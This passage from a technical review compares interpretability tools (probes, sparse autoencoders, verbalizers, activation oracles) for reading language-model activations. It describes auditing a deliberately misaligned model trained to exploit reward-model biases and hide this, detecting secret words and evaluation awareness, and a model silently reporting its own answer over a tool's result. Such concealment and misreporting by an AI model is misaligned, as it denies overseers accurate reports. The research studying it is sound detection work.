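Probes also go out of date. When Dingeto kept training a model, the accuracy of probes fitted to the earlier version fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there but arranged differently. Dingeto ran both versions on the same texts and fitted a linear map, plus a constant offset, from one set of activations to the other. This needed no labels and restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the loss. In 2026, Duan reported the same decay and repair in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Anyone who monitors a model during training therefore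 has to refit the probe regularly, because an outdated probe can miss content that it used to detect.

Verbalizers seem to keep working after light fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused natural language autoencoders on fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest. This fine-tuning probably changed the models much less than Dingeto's continued training did, so the two results don't show that verbalizers last longer than probes.

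### Scoring dictionary features without text

Most scores for dictionary features depend on someone's description of each feature, but sparse probing does not. A researcher picks a few features, trains a small classifier on their coefficients and measures how well it predicts a label. If one or two features predict the label well, the dictionary has isolated the labeled concept.

Such a score is little evidence of the SAE's usefulness until someone compares it with a probe on the original activations, and the result of that comparison depends on how good the probe is. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one study in which SAE classifiers did better than a baseline that used only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and others (2025) added baselines that combined the activations of all the tokens, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank, which shows that a weak baseline can make an SAE look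 useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think the baselines fully explain why the two studies disagree, since both tested ways of combining tokens and they differed in other respects.

The survey also reports a comparison in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language. A direction computed from the original activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The researchers selected a different layer for each method, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

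On artificial data, researchers can count how many of the true directions an SAE finds. In an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, the data came from 128 known directions. One common design, which keeps the *K* largest coefficients on each input, recovered 98.4% of them with *K* = 20 but 23.4% with *K* = 50. Another design recovered all of them when its settings covered the full range of how often features fire, and 3.9% when they didn't. In a real language model nobody knows the true directions, so a bad setting could go unnoticed.

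Researchers can also train several SAEs and check which features recur. A feature that appears in only one is suspect, but a recurring feature can still have the wrong label or play no part in the model's computation.

None of these scores shows why a feature is inactive. The activation may lack the concept, the dictionary may have a gap, or a more specialised feature may have absorbed the concept. Training may also have split the concept, so that citations of British, Indian and American cases each have their own feature and no single feature has high recall for "citations of court cases". A probe's negative output is at least a prediction about the concept the researcher chose.

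### A shared list of labels

A researcher can compare a probe with a free-text explanation by checking the text against each of the probe's labels. In an invented example, 100 activations and 20 labels, such as "about law", "written in French" and "plural subject", make 2,000 pairs, and annotators mark the label as true in 400 of them. For each pair, the probe outputs yes or no, and a judge reads the text and marks the label as asserted, denied or not addressed.

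| Tool | Labels asserted | True among them | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer's text | 150 | 120 | 120/400 = 0.30 | 120/150 = 0.80 |
| Probe | 380 | 340 | 340/400 = 0.85 | 340/380 = 0.89 |

The probe is ahead on both measures, but mostly on coverage. The text leaves out far more than it gets wrong.

The text can make fewer false statements than the probe when silence isn't counted as denial. The text fails to assert 280 true labels. If it denies ten of them and is silent on the other 270, it makes 40 false statements, counting its 30 false assertions. The probe answers for every label, so the 60 true labels it misses are all false denials, and its 40 false assertions bring the total to 100 false statements. The text might suit someone who acts on every statement, but someone who needs to catch every case would prefer the probe.

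A probe's output is usually a probability, so the researcher can also raise the probe's threshold until it finds only 120 true labels, the same number as the text. If the probe then gives 125 labels in total, its precision is 0.96, compared with 0.80 for the text. This comparison tests accuracy better than the table does, because neither tool can gain precision by finding fewer true labels than the other.

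The text will also contain claims that aren't on the list, such as the tenant's deposit or the name at the top of the email. A judge has to check each one, and nobody can compute their coverage because there is no complete list of what the text should have mentioned. It is better to report these claims separately from the listed labels. Suppose the texts make 600 of them and 240 are true, a precision of 0.40. Pooling them with the listed labels would lower the text's precision from 0.80 to 0.48, making the comparison with the probe misleading because the probe wasn't scored on those claims. Leaving them out would hide the main reason for using free text and most of its mistakes.

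Even with these precautions, the comparison favours the probe. The list contains only labels for which somebody had examples, and the probe, unlike the verbalizer, was trained on those examples. Researchers should therefore report how many labelled examples the probe used. They also need a transcript-only baseline, since a judge who reads the original passage might beat both tools.

The same judge can read the labels of the active dictionary features. A missing feature should count as no answer rather than as a "no", for the reasons above.

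A researcher can instead ask an activation oracle about every label, which leaves none unaddressed, but some of the answers may be guesses. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks the oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and compares the oracle's scores for the two words. It then repeats the question with the words in the other order and averages the results, which should cancel out a bias towards the last option. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even simple rephrasings moved their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. They give more weight to what a verbalizer mentions unprompted, because a question gives the oracle a cue to build a plausible answer around.

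An oracle's confidence should be checked separately before anyone treats it like a probe's probability. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses AUC to measure whether confidence is higher on correct answers, and calibration error to measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An oracle that is right on 40% of questions could report 40% confidence every time and have almost no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone pick out the correct answers.

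The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of tool. In the same paper, an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B found the secret word in 6% of cases from activations halfway through the model and in 41% from activations three-quarters of the way through. The researchers chose the layer by testing accuracy, so the layer for a probe in the same comparison should be chosen the same way.

### Classification by text and by probe

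Chalnev ran the most direct comparison of text and probes. In *cycle consistent activation oracles*, he independently of the Anthropic team trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. To test whether each description fitted its own activation, he turned the description back into a vector and looked for the nearest match among 1,000 activations. The nearest match was the original activation in 95.7% of cases.

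He then trained a linear probe for each of six classification tasks and had GPT-5 answer the same yes-or-no questions from the verbalizer's text. The table gives accuracy from the activation at the last token.

| Task | Linear probe | Verbalizer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
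| Past tense or other tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe scores highest in every comparison. The gap is small for topic and tense and very large for language. Chalnev suspected that the verbalizer did badly on language because its training text was all English. A version trained on several languages reached 78.5%, still well below the probe.

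The high retrieval score is consistent with these results. Denamganaï also found that a description can be matched to its own activation among many others without establishing whether individual claims about that activation are true, such as a claim about the person's gender.

These accuracies don't show how often the text was wrong, because GPT-5 had to answer yes or no even when the text didn't mention the subject. On sentiment, 72.5% could mean that the text always addressed sentiment and was wrong 27.5% of the time, or that it addressed sentiment in only 45% of cases, was right in all of them, and GPT-5 guessed half of the rest correctly (0.45 + 0.55/2 = 0.725). The near-chance result for language looks more like omission than error, since an English description of a Dutch sentence may give only the topic. The three-way judgment of "asserts", "denies" or "silent" would separate these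 possibilities.

For arithmetic, Chalnev could show that the verbalizer had missed information in the activation. He gave Qwen expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, a probe identified the first digit every time. The verbalizer's text never gave the full answer, and the correct first digit appeared in 52% of descriptions. That figure may overstate the verbalizer's ability, because it mostly produced the same few numbers, including 10, 12 and 15, and so would often have been right about a first digit of 1 by chance.

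*LatentQA* reports the opposite result. Its verbalizer, LIT, had to supply facts about a subject from the activations of Llama 3 8B, and reportedly beat linear probes by 32.2 percentage points on average. LIT scored 86.9% against the probe's 17.7% on a country's currency, and 68.9% against 5.1% on the country a food comes from. The probe scored higher only on athletes' playing positions, by 75.9% to 65.2%.

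The kind of question probably accounts for most of the difference. Chalnev's questions have two answers, and a dataset of film reviews gives a probe plenty of examples of each. A food can come from dozens of countries, so a probe may have very few examples of each country. LIT can also answer from its own knowledge, which a probe doesn't have. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model reading only the text did as well as LIT on this kind of question, so the 32-point lead is weak evidence that LIT reads activations better than a probe does.

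Activation oracles have done well on seven classification datasets that they hadn't trained on, with tasks such as identifying a text's topic or language and whether a subject is singular or plural. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* compares these results with those of untrained models and of oracles trained on less data, but not with those of linear probes. The results therefore show that oracles can answer new questions, but not how much accuracy, if any, they lose by being this flexible.

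Sometimes no probe is available for comparison. For the invented people with shuffled attributes, often only three to five people shared an attribute, too few to train a probe. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained model. That is poor, but without the oracles there would have been no reading at all. Anthropic hopes that oracles can serve as probes "on demand", with a researcher writing a question instead of collecting examples. It also acknowledges that an oracle might draw conclusions that the studied model never reached.

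### Text and dictionary features on the same activation

A natural language autoencoder and an SAE can read the same activation without labelled examples, so researchers can check whether they agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between the verbalizer's claims and the active SAE features, but say the agreement is hard to measure precisely because the claims are often more specific than the features. For example, a judge might accept a claim about an invented Korean king because an SAE feature for Korean history is active.

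The verbalizer and SAE features can be more useful when they test different parts of one hypothesis. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. To test this, the researchers traced how SAE features influenced the answer, which gave causal evidence that the text couldn't. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's 92 did.

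Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* compares oracles with older tools on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The older tools included SAEs and the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into scores for possible next tokens. The oracle's accuracy was 21% on secret words, compared with 4% for the best older tool that read the model's internals. On a hidden instruction, it was 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle was also more accurate at recovering a user's gender than the best older tool, an SAE method. The researchers wrote two questions for the oracle in each test and used whichever did better on separate validation prompts, but the older methods had also needed tuning by hand.

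The advantage disappeared when the task was to find out what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. An agent with an oracle scored about 2 out of 5, the same as one with a specialised tool for comparing two versions of a model. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the topic, such as risky finance. Most of the models showed no wider misbehaviour that could have earned a higher score, so the test couldn't have distinguished between two good tools. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders did worse than the best comparison methods on a similar task, though better than a baseline with no access to activations.

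### Auditing agents with and without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave each tool to an agent investigating a deliberately misaligned model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained in two stages. The first stage included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score responses during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

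The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned about these preferences as a documented phenomenon, and a list of odd habits wasn't enough. Neither the autoencoder nor the SAE had been trained on the Oxford documents.

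| Training data the agent could search | With the autoencoder | With the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the root cause | No reliable benefit |
| First stage only | No benefit, because search alone did well | No reliable benefit |
| Both stages | Higher success rate | No reliable benefit |

The SAE gave the agent features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the Oxford documents and failed with one that wasn't. This difference illustrates a coverage gap. An SAE is least likely to have a feature for a concept that is rare in its training data, and an auditor can't add the missing data without already knowing what is hidden in the model.

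The autoencoder's text sometimes named the Oxford study or described a response as an instance of "known reward model biases". But the researchers had built the verbalizer from a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the documents. The verbalizer may have decoded the idea from the activation, or it may have recognised a chocolate recipe and filled in the rest from its training. Either way, an auditor finds out something true about what the model learned, but the result is weaker evidence that the activation contained the idea. Building the verbalizer from the original Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two explanations.

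The success also depended on the layer. The team trained both tools on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual preferences but never reward models. An auditor who didn't know where to look might have chosen that later layer.

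The grading may also have helped the autoencoder. The researchers added a clause that gave credit for internal evidence in which the model labels its own behaviour as reward-model bias. The clause is reasonable because the older rules gave such evidence too little credit, but a verbalizer produces such sentences much more readily than an SAE does.

The autoencoder helped agents explain the habits they found, but it didn't significantly increase how many they found. When an agent could search only the first-stage documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and the autoencoder was close to a distraction. Agents with documents from both stages did worse than those with only the first, because they expected the problem to be in the second stage and searched mainly there.

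These results all come from one misaligned model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability tools work on such test models depends strongly on how researchers trained the models. It also suggests a stricter procedure for testing verbalizers. The investigator sees only the tool's descriptions, and two judge prompts score the investigator's conclusion, one for the general topic and the other for the details. For ordinary models with no planted secret, neither autoencoder text nor SAE labels improved predictions of how a prompt edit would change the output.

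### Content that a probe finds and the text gets wrong

When a verbalizer omits something or gets it wrong, a probe can help locate the fault. If the probe can't recover the content either, the activation may not contain it. If the probe can, the verbalizer has failed to express information that was available.

Dingeto found many failures of the latter kind in a set of artificial marketplace stories. Probes recovered certain facts from 55–72% of the activations, but the verbalizer stated them correctly in only 15–26% of cases.

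Bersia and Gaintseva found that training can make an oracle worse at reporting a particular thing. They trained some oracles on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and others on activations from a copy with a secret word. An oracle trained on the copy hiding "leaf" became worse at naming "leaf", though they had expected it to specialize in that copy. The figures below are for copies that gave hints about their word and were trained only on the guessing game.

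| Oracle's training activations | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% |

Probes could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had received it but didn't report it. The researchers traced the failure to changes in the oracle's middle and later layers. This was probably because every training activation contained traces of the word, so mentioning it never helped the oracle answer correctly. An auditor's oracle may therefore overlook content that is always present if it was trained on the suspect model. This doesn't always happen, since the autoencoder for the misaligned Haiku was trained on that model's activations and still mentioned reward models.

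### Using probes to check the text

Dingeto's solution is to train the studied model so that probes can read chosen content, then to check the verbalizer's claims against a probe. The method is called RECAP, for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. During training, small linear predictors read one layer and try to recover facts about the input, such as which of 64 chosen words appeared recently. The model's loss becomes

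*L* = *L*_LM + *w* · *L*_pred

where *L*_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, *L*_pred is the predictors' error, and *w* sets how much that error counts. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. Dingeto never scores the method with these predictors, because they and the model could have adapted to each other. A new probe, fitted afterwards, does the scoring.

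This precaution proved necessary in one run on Pythia-160M with 512 chosen words. The predictors reached a low loss, but a new probe recovered no extra information. The words were so rare that the predictors achieved this loss by always outputting "absent". Giving rare and common cases equal weight solved the problem.

With 64 words and balanced weights, new probes had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a model trained without RECAP. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, which was within the noise. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

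The verbalizer improved too, but much less than the probes. On the RECAP model, 44% of the context words it stated were correct, compared with 6% on the control. It also found 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7% on the control. Dingeto compared it with a probe at equal coverage, adjusting the threshold as in the invented example. The probe's precision was about 0.80, and the verbalizer's was between 0.44 and 0.63, depending on the version. None of the changes to the training closed the gap, including a larger reconstructor and a direct reward for true claims.

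The probe is therefore better at detecting these words from the activation, and it can also check the verbalizer's claims. On the RECAP model, its AUC for separating true claims from false ones was 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the control. It flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of its flags were correct. Because the probe reads the activation and not the explanation, this check can also help when somebody has altered the explanation to make it score well.

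The score of 0.82 on the control suggests that probes can catch some false claims in a model that nobody has retrained. RECAP improves the probe's score only on the chosen content. For words that Dingeto had left out of training, the probe's AUC was 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the control. This improvement also wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place or return at intervals.

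With an existing model, a researcher can use the tools in sequence. If the verbalizer produces an unexpected explanation, such as "the user is a Russian speaker", the researcher can collect conversations with and without that property, train a probe on them and test it on the activation the verbalizer explained. This works for claims about a user's language because people can label the examples. For a claim such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", the researcher would first need conversations in which the model's intention was known.
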